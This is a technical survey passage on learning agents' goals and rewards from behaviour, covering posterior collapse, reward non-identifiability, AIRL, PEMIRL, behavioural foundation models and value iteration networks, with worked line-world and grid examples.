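A decoder can also predict without using z at all. Statisticians call this posterior collapse, because the distribution of z given the data, the posterior, becomes equal to the prior. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that this happens exactly when the likelihood is the same for every value of z. The proof is one application of Bayes' rule:

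p(z | x) ∝ p(z) p(x | z)

The posterior over z equals the prior exactly when p(x | z) does not depend on z.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with data drawn from two well-separated clusters and a very flexible model with a cluster variable. One best-fitting solution gives each cluster its own value of the variable. Another fits equally well, but each value generates the entire data set. The problem therefore lies in the model and data as well as the training procedure. Predictors of behaviour are prone to this problem whenever the decoder also receives the agent's past, because the decoder can then work out what it needs without z. The problem is also unavoidable if all the agents in the training data have the same goal.

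Action Chunking Transformers (ACT), a popular robot controller, shows how long an ignored variable can go unnoticed. ACT learns from human demonstrations to output short sequences of movements. In training, an encoder compresses each demonstrated sequence into a vector meant to capture the demonstrator's style. The original paper reported that success fell from 35.3% to 2% without the encoder. Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, could not reproduce this drop. With the original images and ten pairs of training runs, the encoder added 3.3 percentage points to the success rate, with a confidence interval from −7.0 to +13.6. Replacing the vector with zeros, or with the vector from another sequence, changed the reconstruction error by less than 1%.

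The penalty on information in the vector is one likely reason it goes almost unused. ACT multiplies this penalty by 10, so storing a hundredth of a nat (a nat is about 1.44 bits) adds 0.1 to the loss, more than the reconstruction error of about 0.09. But the vector stayed almost unused even when Kang cut the multiplier to 0.001, and he does not settle on a cause.

### When the variable absorbs too much

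Removing the penalty made ACT's decoder use the vector. On one task, this decoder's reconstruction error was 84% lower with the encoder's vector than with zeros in its place. Kang then trained simple regressions, called probes, to predict the style of a whole demonstration from the vector, including its speed, smoothness and timing. They did no better than guessing the average. Probes did predict the speed of the short sequence given to the encoder (R² = 0.61, where 1 is perfect). The vector had stored that short movement, which helps the decoder reproduce it but contains little information about the person.

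Other learned variables also store things that aren't goals. ToMnet's embedding separated clockwise from anticlockwise wall followers, and Higashi's varied with the learning rate. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) analyses the problem in networks that infer a hidden action from consecutive video frames. These networks are trained to reconstruct the next frame, so information about irrelevant changes in the scene leaks into the variable. In *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026), a linear probe recovered up to 79% of the pattern of background changes from such a variable.

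Preference and skill are hard to separate even in principle. In the line world, an agent's policy depends on the product of β and the cost of a step, so an agent with β = 2 and a step cost of 1 takes every step with the same probabilities as one with β = 1 and a step cost of 2. The first agent is more careful and the second cares more about the cost of each step, but an observer can't distinguish them from any walk on this line. An encoder that stores one number for both preference and skill predicts just as well there as one that stores them separately, but it will be wrong in a situation that changes what the agent cares about without changing how careful it is.

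### Many rewards fit one behaviour

Inverse planning has the same difficulty, although it starts with a hand-written planner. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found that the set is large. It always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it. In the line world with A on the left, a reward for reaching A, a reward for reaching cell −3 and a penalty for every step to the right each make walking left optimal. Ng and Russell suggest heuristics for choosing among these rewards, such as preferring the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

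The choice among rewards that fit the observed behaviour matters when the scene changes. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they choose. Some take any fitting reward, some guard against the worst one, and some average over all of them. Averaging needs a prior, and they show that even a uniform prior over rewards makes some policies more probable than others.

More varied observations help identify the reward as long as the planner is known. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows this for agents that are also rewarded for acting somewhat randomly. The reward can be identified by observing such an agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments. Moving the objects on the line varies the environment in a similar way.

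### Why behaviour cannot separate reward from planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the planner is known. People make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how they plan.

1. Describe the agent as a pair (p, R), in which the planner p turns the reward function R into a policy. Suppose that the observer knows the agent's policy π perfectly. Any pair with p(R) = π is a possible explanation.
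2. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner returns π whatever reward it receives. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour rules out no reward at all.
3. A preference for simple explanations might narrow the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Since applying p to R gives π, no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
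4. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because each adds only a few lines to π. One combines the planner that always returns π with a reward of zero. Another takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and its reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 otherwise. The last always takes the worst action and reverses the sign of that reward.
5. The pair that people would find reasonable is probably longer. It has to specify how biased each decision is, and people disagree about that even when they agree on what somebody did.
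6. Reversing the signs of both the reasonable planner and the reasonable reward gives another pair of about the same length. In this version the agent hates everything it appears to want and is very bad at avoiding it.

Preferring simpler explanations therefore favours the absurd ones and doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and cannot get them from observations alone. Step 5 is a conjecture that they support with examples, such as the different effects of anchoring on what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. The steps about program length depend on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the reasonable pair the shortest.

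The result is less damaging for prediction than for finding out what people want. The sign-reversed pair makes the same predictions as the reasonable one in every scene, under any dynamics, because the two reversals cancel. A robot that tries to help the agent, however, still needs to know which pair is right. The other absurd pairs encode only the observed policy. If somebody swaps the "left" and "right" buttons, these pairs predict that the agent will keep pressing "left" in the same places, and they make no predictions for states where π is unknown.

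A predictor that learns its variable z and its decoder together has the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, with z as the reward and the decoder as the planner. The loss depends only on the two combined. A planner that always returns the agent's policy π corresponds to a decoder that ignores z. A greedy planner with a reward for whatever π does corresponds to a z that stores the agent's habits and a decoder that reads them out. Training one decoder on many agents rules out the first case if the agents behave differently, because the predictions then have to depend on z. It doesn't rule out the second unless z is too small to hold a list of habits.

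*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested learning the demonstrator's planner and reward jointly. This sometimes estimated the reward better than assuming the wrong planner did. The gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with one a network could learn, and the paper recommends a middle way that builds in known human biases.

### Labels, lists, compression and varied scenes

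Labelled goals, where available, remove the ambiguity most directly. *Act with Intent* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) uses a large vision-language model to describe the purpose of each demonstrated robot movement, then trains the robot's controller to reproduce the model's internal representation of that purpose. To keep the decoder from ignoring the intent variable, half of the updates let it reach the scene and the instruction only through that variable. An extra loss term also penalises the decoder unless the correct variable gives clearly better predictions than one from another example. To the same end, PEMIRL, a method that infers rewards from a few demonstrations, adds a training term that encourages the variable to carry information about behaviour.

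On a simulated benchmark of four tasks, one controller's average success rate rose from 64.3% to 84.7%. Most of the increase came from a single task, which went from 36% to 96%, while the others gained between 4 and 12 percentage points. With real robots, the average rose from 62.0% to 68.7%. The variable now represents the purpose that the labelling model assigns, so the model's errors become part of the variable's definition.

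In HBToM and BIPaCK, the modeller fixes the goal variable's meaning by listing the candidate goals. If the variable can only take the values "A" and "B", and the decoder looks up where the chosen object is, the variable can't store "left". It also can't store a goal that the modeller omitted from the list.

The compression penalty limits how much habit and noise the variable can hold, but it penalises goal information too. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) measured the goal information in the variable by holding the body's state fixed and giving the encoder 32 different goals in turn. In the finished model, about half of the variation in the latent variable came from the goal. During training, the amount of goal information changed with the strength of the penalty and rose when the researchers relaxed it. *Trajectory Forecasting through Low-Rank Adaptation of Discrete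 Latent Codes* (2024), which forecasts pedestrian movement, uses another form of compression in which the encoder chooses from a learned list of codes. This counteracts posterior collapse, but the codes aren't labelled with what they represent.

Varied scenes directly address the confusion between goal and route and need no labels, so they are the most useful remedy for predictors that must handle moved objects. They are easy to produce in a simulator but scarce in recordings of people. No number of them can settle the question in step 6 above.

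### HiVAE's belief, desire and intention layers

The names of latent variables matter most when a network is designed around mental states. *HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) stacks three latent variables named belief, desire and intention, after a standard theory of practical reasoning. The encoder combines the path so far with a graph of the environment, and each layer receives this encoding and the layers before it. A final network turns all three variables into a probability for each possible destination. Training uses the true destination as a label, a KL penalty and a reconstruction loss for each layer, none of which refers to beliefs or desires.

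The test environment is a map of a university campus with 3,185 nodes. A simulator gave each of 100 agents its own preferences over destinations and sent it on 1,000 trips along shortest paths. Training used 70% of the trips. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so 0 is perfect and a uniform guess over all nodes scores almost 1.

| Share of the path visible | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
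|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian goal inference | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.740 | 0.420 |
| ToMnet | 0.858 | 0.745 | 0.722 | 0.718 |
| HiVAE | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.102 | 0.102 |

HiVAE outperforms the other models by a very large margin, but its score hardly changes between seeing a quarter of the path and seeing nearly all of it. A predictor that infers the destination from the walk should improve as the walker gets closer. If an input revealed the destination, the score would be flat in this way, and the paper reports no check for such an input. The significance test compares the models on only ten trajectories.

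In the first robustness test, each agent walked past a decoy, its least preferred destination, on the way to its favourite. The other models gave the decoy more probability as the agent approached it, while HiVAE kept that probability low. Doering and colleagues attribute this to the agent's past preferences, but they also acknowledge that HiVAE treats all agents identically, so it has no record of what an individual prefers. The test also measures only the decoy's probability, which a model can keep low without identifying the true destination.

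For the second test, they changed each agent's preferences substantially and generated new trips. HiVAE was slightly less accurate on these trips. Its score rose by 0.02 to 0.03, which the text describes as a mild improvement, but the table's caption says that a rise means worse predictions. The caption must be right, because some of the baselines' changes are so large that the opposite reading would make their Brier scores negative. HiVAE's score was still stable, which is unsurprising for a network without individual preferences, because random changes in 100 agents largely cancel in the population. The Bayesian baseline got much worse (by 0.84 with 95% of the path visible), although Doering and colleagues expected it to be unaffected. This suggests that the two sets of trips differed in more than the agents' preferences.

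The ablation compared the full three-layer model with a version that had only the belief and desire layers and one that had only the belief layer. The full model did best, though the paper gives no figures. Even a large difference would show only that more layers help, since relabelling the layers "one", "two" and "three" would leave every result unchanged. The simulated agents also plan shortest paths on the true map, so no agent has a false belief, and a belief layer can learn nothing from the data that the map doesn't already provide.

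Doering and colleagues acknowledge that the layers "lack explicit grounding to actual mental states" and propose extra training objectives. Trips to the same destination should have similar desire vectors, belief vectors should predict visible features of the environment, and intention vectors should match the next few waypoints. These objectives would give the layers different functions, but a vector that predicts features of the environment may still be unrelated to what the agent believes about it. Their other destination predictor was instead trained with the simulator's true preferences and beliefs as labels.

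### Swapping the variable and changing the scene

Two interventions test whether a learned variable z works as a goal. The researcher can infer z from one agent and give it to the decoder in place of another agent's z, or keep z fixed and change the scene. The line world shows what each intervention can reveal. The table gives the predicted probability that the first step is to the right, for decoders trained on equal numbers of agents that want A and agents that want B.

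| What z holds | z from an A-seeker, A on the left | z from a B-seeker, A on the left | z from an A-seeker, A on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The direction | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Nothing that the decoder uses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Swapping z between agents can show that the predictor ignores z, but not whether z represents an object or a direction. Only the test in the last column can distinguish these, because it keeps the agent's z and moves the objects.

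Published tests mostly swap one learned variable for another and check how the predictions change. Shuffling ToMnet's embeddings between agents made its predictions worse than an even guess, which shows that the decoder used them. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), a variable inferred from one video of human hands changed the predicted hand movement in another video and left the scene largely intact, though the evidence is three examples. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) reports that replacing a robot's latent variables with those from a different task raised the prediction loss by 248%, and replacing them with those from another attempt at the same task raised it by 190%. If the variables had mainly represented the purpose of the task, the second swap should have raised the loss much less. WALA's variables are meant to encode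 actions, so this is not a defect, but the same result would cast doubt on a variable that was meant to represent a goal.

A forecast's sensitivity to a learned variable is also weak evidence, on its own, of what that variable represents. *Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) reports that disturbing the model's latent variable mid-forecast changed the phase of the movement while the pose stayed stable. The decoder clearly uses the variable, but the phase of a movement is not a goal.

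Researchers more often train a probe to read the agent's preference from the embedding, or plot the embeddings and colour them by preference. A successful probe shows only that the embedding contains information that predicts the preference. If A was always on the left in training, a probe for "wants A" will be perfectly accurate on an embedding that stores "left". The decoder may also ignore this information. Kang generated demonstrations in which a coin toss decided whether the robot handed over a cube high or low. A classifier recovered the choice from the centre of the encoder's output distribution with 57–73% accuracy (chance is 50%), but the vectors that the decoder received barely improved its reconstructions.

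The intervention tests also have a weakness, because they examine the variable and the decoder together. Suppose z correctly holds "A", and the researcher adds a wall that requires a detour unlike any in training. The forecast may be wrong only because the decoder can't produce the detour, and the test would wrongly count against the variable. Moving the objects in an open scene keeps the route simple, so a failure there points to z or to the decoder's use of it. Adding a wall is informative only after the predictor has passed that simpler test.

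## Using the variable to select a reward, then replanning

A predictor whose goal variable is correct can still fail when a new wall appears, because its decoder has never produced the detour. One remedy is to use the variable to select a reward function, then run an optimisation algorithm to find behaviour that scores well under it in the new scene. A network still learns the reward from past behaviour, but the last step resembles inverse planning, with a general-purpose optimiser in place of the hand-written planner.

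The learned reward must still lead to the right behaviour after the scene changes. This isn't guaranteed, because many rewards fit the same behaviour, and some give the agent reward for repeating its old moves.

### Learning a reward with a classifier

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method known as AIRL. It needs an expert's demonstrations and an environment to practise in, but no written model of the dynamics. A policy π learns to behave like the expert, while a classifier, the discriminator, estimates whether a given step came from the expert or from the policy:

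D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

The learned function f will serve as the reward. Training the discriminator adjusts f so that D is high for the expert's steps and low for the policy's. The policy then learns by reinforcement learning to maximise log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s), the learned reward plus a bonus for varied actions. Once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs D = 0.5 everywhere. Setting D = 0.5 in the formula gives f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s), where π_E is the expert's policy.

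This reward is valid, but it only reflects what the expert did. In the line world, an agent that wants A steps left with probability 0.88, so the reward f is ln 0.88 = −0.13 for "left" and ln 0.12 = −2.12 for "right". If somebody swaps the buttons, "left" still has the higher reward, so an agent trained on f walks away from A.

### Why a reward that depends only on the state can survive

Fu and colleagues trace the problem to reward shaping. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. When the discounted rewards along a path are summed, each γΦ(s′) cancels the −Φ(s′) of the next step, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. It is therefore impossible to tell from demonstrations whether a learned reward contains such a term. If the reward is a function of state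 and action, γΦ(s′) becomes γΦ(T(s, a)), where T(s, a) is the state the action led to under the original dynamics. When the dynamics change, the terms no longer cancel.

Their solution splits f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h accounts for the shaping, and only g is kept as the reward. For deterministic environments in which the true reward depends only on the state, Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant. In the line world, g would reward being at A and would not depend on buttons. More generally, they prove that if the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and the learned one gives the right policy in the training environment, then the two give the same optimal policy under any dynamics. A learned reward that depends on anything besides the state cannot have this guarantee.

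The result requires that chains of links connect every state in the training environment to every other, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. A line on which the agent has to move at every step does not meet this condition, because even cells lead only to odd ones and vice versa. With γ = 0.9, a learner could add 1 to the reward of every even cell and subtract 0.9 from every odd one. From a given starting cell, these changes have the same discounted total whichever way the agent walks, so no demonstration could reveal them. If somebody then added a "stay" button, the agent might stay on an even cell to keep receiving the extra reward. The condition would have held if the button had been there during training.

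Fu and colleagues tested the learned reward by changing the environment and training a new policy on it. The demonstrations came from agents trained on a true reward, which Fu and colleagues hid from the learner and used for scoring. In one task, a point had to reach a target in a small maze whose wall moved between training and test. They report a score of −8.82 for the state-only reward, close to the true reward's −8.45. A version whose reward also depended on actions scored −31.2. Reusing the policy learned by GAIL, an imitation method with a similar discriminator but no reusable reward, scored −29.9. In the other task, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to run forwards after it had lost the use of two legs. The state-only reward led to a new crawling gait and a score of 130.3, compared with 315.5 for the true reward and negative scores for every other method.

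Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can lower performance. On imitation tasks where the environment stayed the same, the state-only version scored 891.9 on a simulated running cheetah, while the unrestricted version scored 1,839.8, probably because the expert's reward depended on how it moved as well as where it was. People also care about effort, and a state-only reward can't penalize jumping over a wall more than stepping to the same place.

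### PEMIRL

AIRL learns one reward for one expert. Given demonstrations from agents with different goals, it learns an average of their rewards. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) added a goal variable m, which they call a context variable. Their method, PEMIRL, trains an encoder q(m | τ), which infers m from a demonstrated trajectory τ, together with a reward f(s, a, m) and a policy π(a | s, m). The demonstrations are unlabelled and aren't grouped by goal.

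1. The encoder reads a demonstration and infers m.
2. The policy acts in the environment with this m held fixed.
3. The discriminator, which has AIRL's form with m as an extra input, learns to tell the policy's steps from the demonstrated ones. This updates f.
4. The policy learns to earn more of the updated reward.

As in AIRL, f consists of a part that depends only on the state, here r(s, m), and a shaping term.

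Nothing in these steps forces the reward to use m. Yu and colleagues note that f could simply ignore it, which is the same failure as posterior collapse. They therefore add a term that raises the mutual information between m and behaviour, meaning how much one reveals about the other:

L_info = E[log q(m | τ)]

The average runs over values of m and over the trajectories that the learned reward produces for each m. Suppose there are two equally likely goals. If the reward ignores m, both values lead to the same behaviour, the encoder can do no better than chance, and the term is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If the two behaviours are easy to tell apart, the term rises to 0. The term also trains the encoder to infer m from the behaviour that the reward produces. In inverse planning, inference matches the reward's behaviour automatically.

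In a test on a changed maze, PEMIRL scored −39.2 without this term and −14.1 with it.

### The same variable with a policy and with a reward

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on four simulated tasks. A point moved around a barrier to a target, an ant walked forwards or backwards, a robot arm swept an object to a target, and another arm pushed a mug. The networks saw one demonstration of the test task and had to carry it out. The researchers compared PEMIRL with two methods that also infer m but only imitate. Meta-IL trains a policy on m and the demonstrations, and Meta-InfoGAIL adds a discriminator.

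When the environment stayed the same, a policy conditioned on m was enough. In the maze, on targets absent from training, Meta-IL scored −6.7, Meta-InfoGAIL −7.7 and PEMIRL's own policy −7.4. The expert scored −5.2 and random movement −51.4.

Yu and colleagues then repeated the two changes from the AIRL experiments. They showed a demonstration in the original environment, then either moved the barrier to the other side or disabled two of the ant's legs, keeping the goal the same.

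| Source of the behaviour | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-IL's policy, given m | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL's policy, given m | −29.4 | −51.1 |
| PEMIRL's policy, given m | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward (no m) | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy trained on Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator | −29.7 | −38.7 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward, given m | −9.0 | 152.6 |
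| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

PEMIRL's policy and its reward receive m from the same encoder. The policy moved the point along the old route into the barrier, while a new policy trained on the reward reached the target. So m held enough information about the target, but the original policy failed to turn it into the right movement. Retraining alone wasn't enough, since it didn't help with AIRL's reward or Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator.

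The comparison puts the policy at a disadvantage because it had trained with the barrier on only one side. When its training included moved and shrunken obstacles, ToMnet-G's decoder adapted to such changes as well as a planner did, and a policy trained on many barrier positions might have done the same here. The experiment doesn't show how replanning compares with a decoder trained on such variation.

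The ant result is weaker evidence about the variable than the maze result. There were only two ant tasks, forwards and backwards, so m only had to encode one binary choice and the test direction can't have been new. The retrained ant also scored less than half as much as the expert. In the maze, an appendix gives scores between −10.6 and −15.4 for different sizes of m. These are all somewhat worse than the −9.0 in the main results, and the appendix doesn't explain the difference. Even the worst score is far better than that of any copied policy.

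All these scores measure how well a new agent performs the task. A method can score well without predicting the original agent's movements, because two routes around a barrier can earn nearly the same reward. The retrained ant also shows what an agent does after long practice with its new body. An ant that has just lost the use of two legs would probably try its old gait first, so the copied policy might predict those first steps better.

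### What replanning requires

The optimiser in these experiments, trust region policy optimisation, has no built-in knowledge of mazes or legs. It improves a policy by trial and error, so it can replace the hand-written planner without anyone writing down the dynamics. But it has to be run in an environment with the new dynamics, so a forecaster would need a simulator that already contains the new fence or the disabled legs.

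It also needs a lot of practice, too much for a self-driving car to repeat for each pedestrian. Training a new policy took 5.4 million simulation steps in the changed maze and 18 million with the disabled ant. PEMIRL's entire original training on the ant took 13.8 million. The learned reward accounts for only a small part of the practice needed, because training on the true reward took 4 million and 15 million steps.

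### Storing the policies in advance

Another approach is to optimise for many rewards beforehand and look up the right policy later. The idea builds on successor features, which *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes as a way of representing values that separates the environment's dynamics from the reward. If a vector of features φ(s) describes each state, a policy's successor features are the expected discounted sum of the features it encounters. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of its successor features, so evaluating the policy under a new reward only requires new weights.

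A demonstration yields a vector in the same way. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) adds up the observed features as φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …, averages over demonstrations, then looks for a policy whose expected sum matches. Its features may also depend on the action. In the line world with two features, "at A" and "at B", and γ = 0.9, a walk from cell 0 to A at cell −3 gives (0.9³, 0) = (0.73, 0). This vector records that the walk reached A and how long it took, but not the route. With a feature for each cell, it would also record the route, so whether the vector describes a goal or a path depends on the choice of features.

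Forward-backward representations learn the features as well. For a policy π, the successor measure M(s, a, s′) is the expected discounted number of future visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The value of the action under any reward r is then Σ r(s′) M(s, a, s′), summed over the states s′. The method approximates M with two networks, F and B, and a family of policies π_z, one for each vector z:

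M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ B(s′) ρ(s′)

π_z(s) = the action a that maximises F(s, a, z)ᵀ z

Here ρ is the distribution of states in the training data. The networks learn from recorded movements without rewards. For many random values of z, training makes the predicted visits from one state agree with those from the next. After training, the z for a reward r is the average of B(s) r(s) over the training states, z = E[B(s) r(s)]. The goal of reaching a particular state corresponds to a reward at that state only, so its z is proportional to B of that state.

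A demonstration comes without a reward. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, describe the basic procedure as a search for the z whose policy best reproduces the expert's actions:

z = argmin_z E[L(π_z(s), a)]

The average is over the demonstrated states s and actions a, and L measures the difference between the two actions. F and B stay fixed, and the search changes only z. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, showed that the same stored model can also use a demonstration in other ways, such as by matching its features or first converting it into a reward or a goal. An earlier workshop version by Pirotta and colleagues reports that the resulting policies matched and often beat the leading methods for imitation from recorded data, and took seconds to produce instead of hours.

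In the terms used for the other predictors, the search for z is the encoder and π_z is the decoder. Optimisation produced this decoder, so unlike an ordinary imitator it can contain good routes to places that no demonstration reached. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, list the absence of any learning or planning at test time as a feature of the approach. In late 2024, *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* described the existing version as effective only on toy problems and fairly simple movement tasks, and proposed improvements. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues have since extended the approach to a simulated humanoid that follows motions, goals or rewards.

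### Stored policies under new dynamics

The stored policies already include the old dynamics. Suppose that the agent on the line can also stay where it is, and that z stands for "be at A". With γ = 0.9, pressing "left" at cell 0 brings the agent to A after three steps, for a discounted total of 8.1 visits. Pressing "right" first delays its arrival by two steps, which lowers the total to 6.6. F and z reproduce these totals. If the buttons are then swapped, the total becomes 8.1 for "right" and 6.6 for "left", but F hasn't changed and π_z still presses "left". A new wall has the same effect, since it also changes where an action leads. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly defines such a model for one given dynamical system.

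The approach handles a new goal in a familiar place with almost no extra computation, but it cannot handle a new obstacle. For AIRL and PEMIRL, a new obstacle is no harder than a new goal, but both methods need fresh training in either case.

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) is one recent attempt to loosen this tie. Agrawal and colleagues describe two earlier remedies, an encoder that estimates the current dynamics and an architecture with a memory. Both need pretraining data from many different dynamics, and a learned decoder has the same requirement if it is to handle new obstacles.

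Agrawal and colleagues themselves use data from a single environment and change only how the demonstration selects z. They replace the average loss with the worst average that could arise if the dynamics differed slightly:

min_z max_T E_T[L(π_z(s), π_E(s))]

T ranges over dynamics whose transition probabilities lie within a distance ε of the original ones, and E_T averages over the states the expert would visit under T. Suppose one candidate z reproduces the expert perfectly in nine of ten equally common states and has a loss of 1 in the tenth, while another has a loss of 0.15 in every state. The first has the lower ordinary average loss (0.10 against 0.15). If the changed dynamics could move a further fifth of all visits into the bad state, the first candidate's loss would rise to 0.30, so the second is better under the robust criterion.

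In three simulated bodies, this choice of z performed consistently and substantially better than the ordinary one when Agrawal and colleagues perturbed the dynamics, and it remained competitive when they didn't. Their simpler variant, which the example follows, uses a loose bound that lets a share of visits as large as γε/(1 − γ) move. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that share is 0.99, so a 1% change in each transition would permit almost any distribution of states. A second, slower variant excludes distributions that no dynamics could produce.

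The expert in the formula keeps its old policy π_E under every T. The method therefore protects an imitator from drifting into states where it copies badly, as it might after a change in friction, but doesn't compute how the expert would adapt to the change. For example, a person who notices that two buttons have been swapped will press the other one, but the criterion doesn't optimize for that response at any value of ε.

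### Averaging over the rewards that fit

To choose a reward without assuming its form, Lazzati and Metelli propose the average of all rewards that fit the demonstrations, which they call the reward centroid. For a fixed policy, expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy with the smallest average shortfall over many rewards is the best policy for their mean, and finding it takes only one planning run. Their prior bounds the values that a reward induces instead of the reward itself, which makes every policy equally likely to be demonstrated in the original environment.

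The centroid then has a simple formula. If the expert acts optimally and always takes the same action in a given state, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to that action and 0 to any other in the states the expert visited. In states without data, the estimator assigns 1/A to every action, where A is the number of actions. If the expert is also rewarded for acting somewhat randomly, the centroid is log π_E(a | s), exactly the reward AIRL learns without its state-only restriction.

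Lazzati and Metelli simulated the result in a 10-by-10 grid in which the arrow actions reversed direction after the demonstrations. Planning with the centroid largely repeated the expert's actions, much like a policy designed to match the expert's visits and actions as closely as possible.

On the line with a "stay" button, suppose that the expert walked left from cell 0 to A and stayed there, and that "left" and "right" are then swapped. Pressing "right" three times gives no reward but takes the agent to A, where staying gives a reward of 1 per step. The agent can instead shuttle between cells 0 and 1. Pressing "left" at cell 0 gives 1 and moves it to cell 1, where the expert never went and every action gives 1/3. At γ = 0.7 the total discounted rewards are 1.1 for going to A and 2.4 for shuttling, so the planner predicts that the agent never reaches A. At γ = 0.95 they are 17.1 and 13.5,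 so it predicts that the agent goes to A. The prediction thus depends on the discount factor the modeller assumes, and the agent reaches A only because the demonstration also showed the expert staying there.

Lazzati and Metelli present the centroid as the best choice when no further information is available, but acknowledge that Fu and colleagues found this kind of reward unreliable in new environments. AIRL and PEMIRL transferred better because their designers assumed that agents value states rather than particular actions. This assumption is substantive, though reasonable for somebody walking to a shop.

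The centroid method also works only for small sets of separately listed states. If a state includes the positions of the objects, swapping A and B puts the agent in states without any data, where every action gets the same reward and replanning can't predict what the agent will do. A reward learned by a network can at least generalize from the demonstrated states to similar ones.

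## Learning the planner inside the predictor

Replanning with a learned reward takes millions of practice steps in the changed scene, and stored policies are based on the old one. A decoder would avoid both problems if it took the new map as input and computed the route in a single pass through the network. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) presents such a network. It copies the structure of value iteration, the planning algorithm that Rabinowitz and colleagues used to generate their simulated agents' behaviour.

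### Value iteration on a small grid

Value iteration gives every state a value, which is the best discounted total of future rewards that an agent can collect from there. All values start at zero. The algorithm then updates them together, over and over, and each round of updates is a sweep:

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. For each action, the rule adds the immediate reward to the expected discounted value of the next state, then keeps the largest total.

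In this example, an agent can move up, down, left or right on a three-by-three grid. It starts in the top left cell, the goal is in the top right cell, and walls fill the top middle and centre cells. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other move earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The only route to the goal runs down the left side, along the bottom and up the right side, which takes six steps.

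| Sweep | Top left (start) | Middle left | Bottom left | Bottom middle | Bottom right | Middle right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

The first sweep gives a value only to the middle right cell, the only cell with a move that enters the goal. The second gives the bottom right cell 0.9 times that value, and later sweeps continue back along the route. During the first five sweeps, every action at the start is worth 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. The sixth sweep makes "down" the best action there. In general, each sweep carries information about the goal one step further, so a goal L steps away affects the agent's choice only after L sweeps.

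Suppose the top wall is removed. The top middle cell gets a value of 1 in the first sweep and the start gets 0.9 in the second, so the best first move changes from "down" to "right". The same rule produces both routes from different maps.

### A network made of sweeps

In a grid, a cell's new value depends only on its neighbours, and the rule is the same everywhere, as in a convolutional layer. Tamar and colleagues therefore built each sweep of value iteration as such a layer. Their value iteration network (VIN) produces an action in four stages.

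1. A small convolutional network turns the map, with the goal marked on it, into a reward for each cell.
2. One filter per action combines the rewards and values of the neighbouring cells, and each cell keeps the highest result. The network repeats this K times with the same filters.
3. The network looks up the values of the actions at the agent's current position.
4. A final layer turns these values into a probability for each action.

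Every stage is differentiable, so training can trace an error in the predicted action back through all K sweeps and adjust the rewards and filters that caused it. The training data contain only maps, goals and an expert's actions, so the network is not given the penalty for an obstacle or the result of an action.

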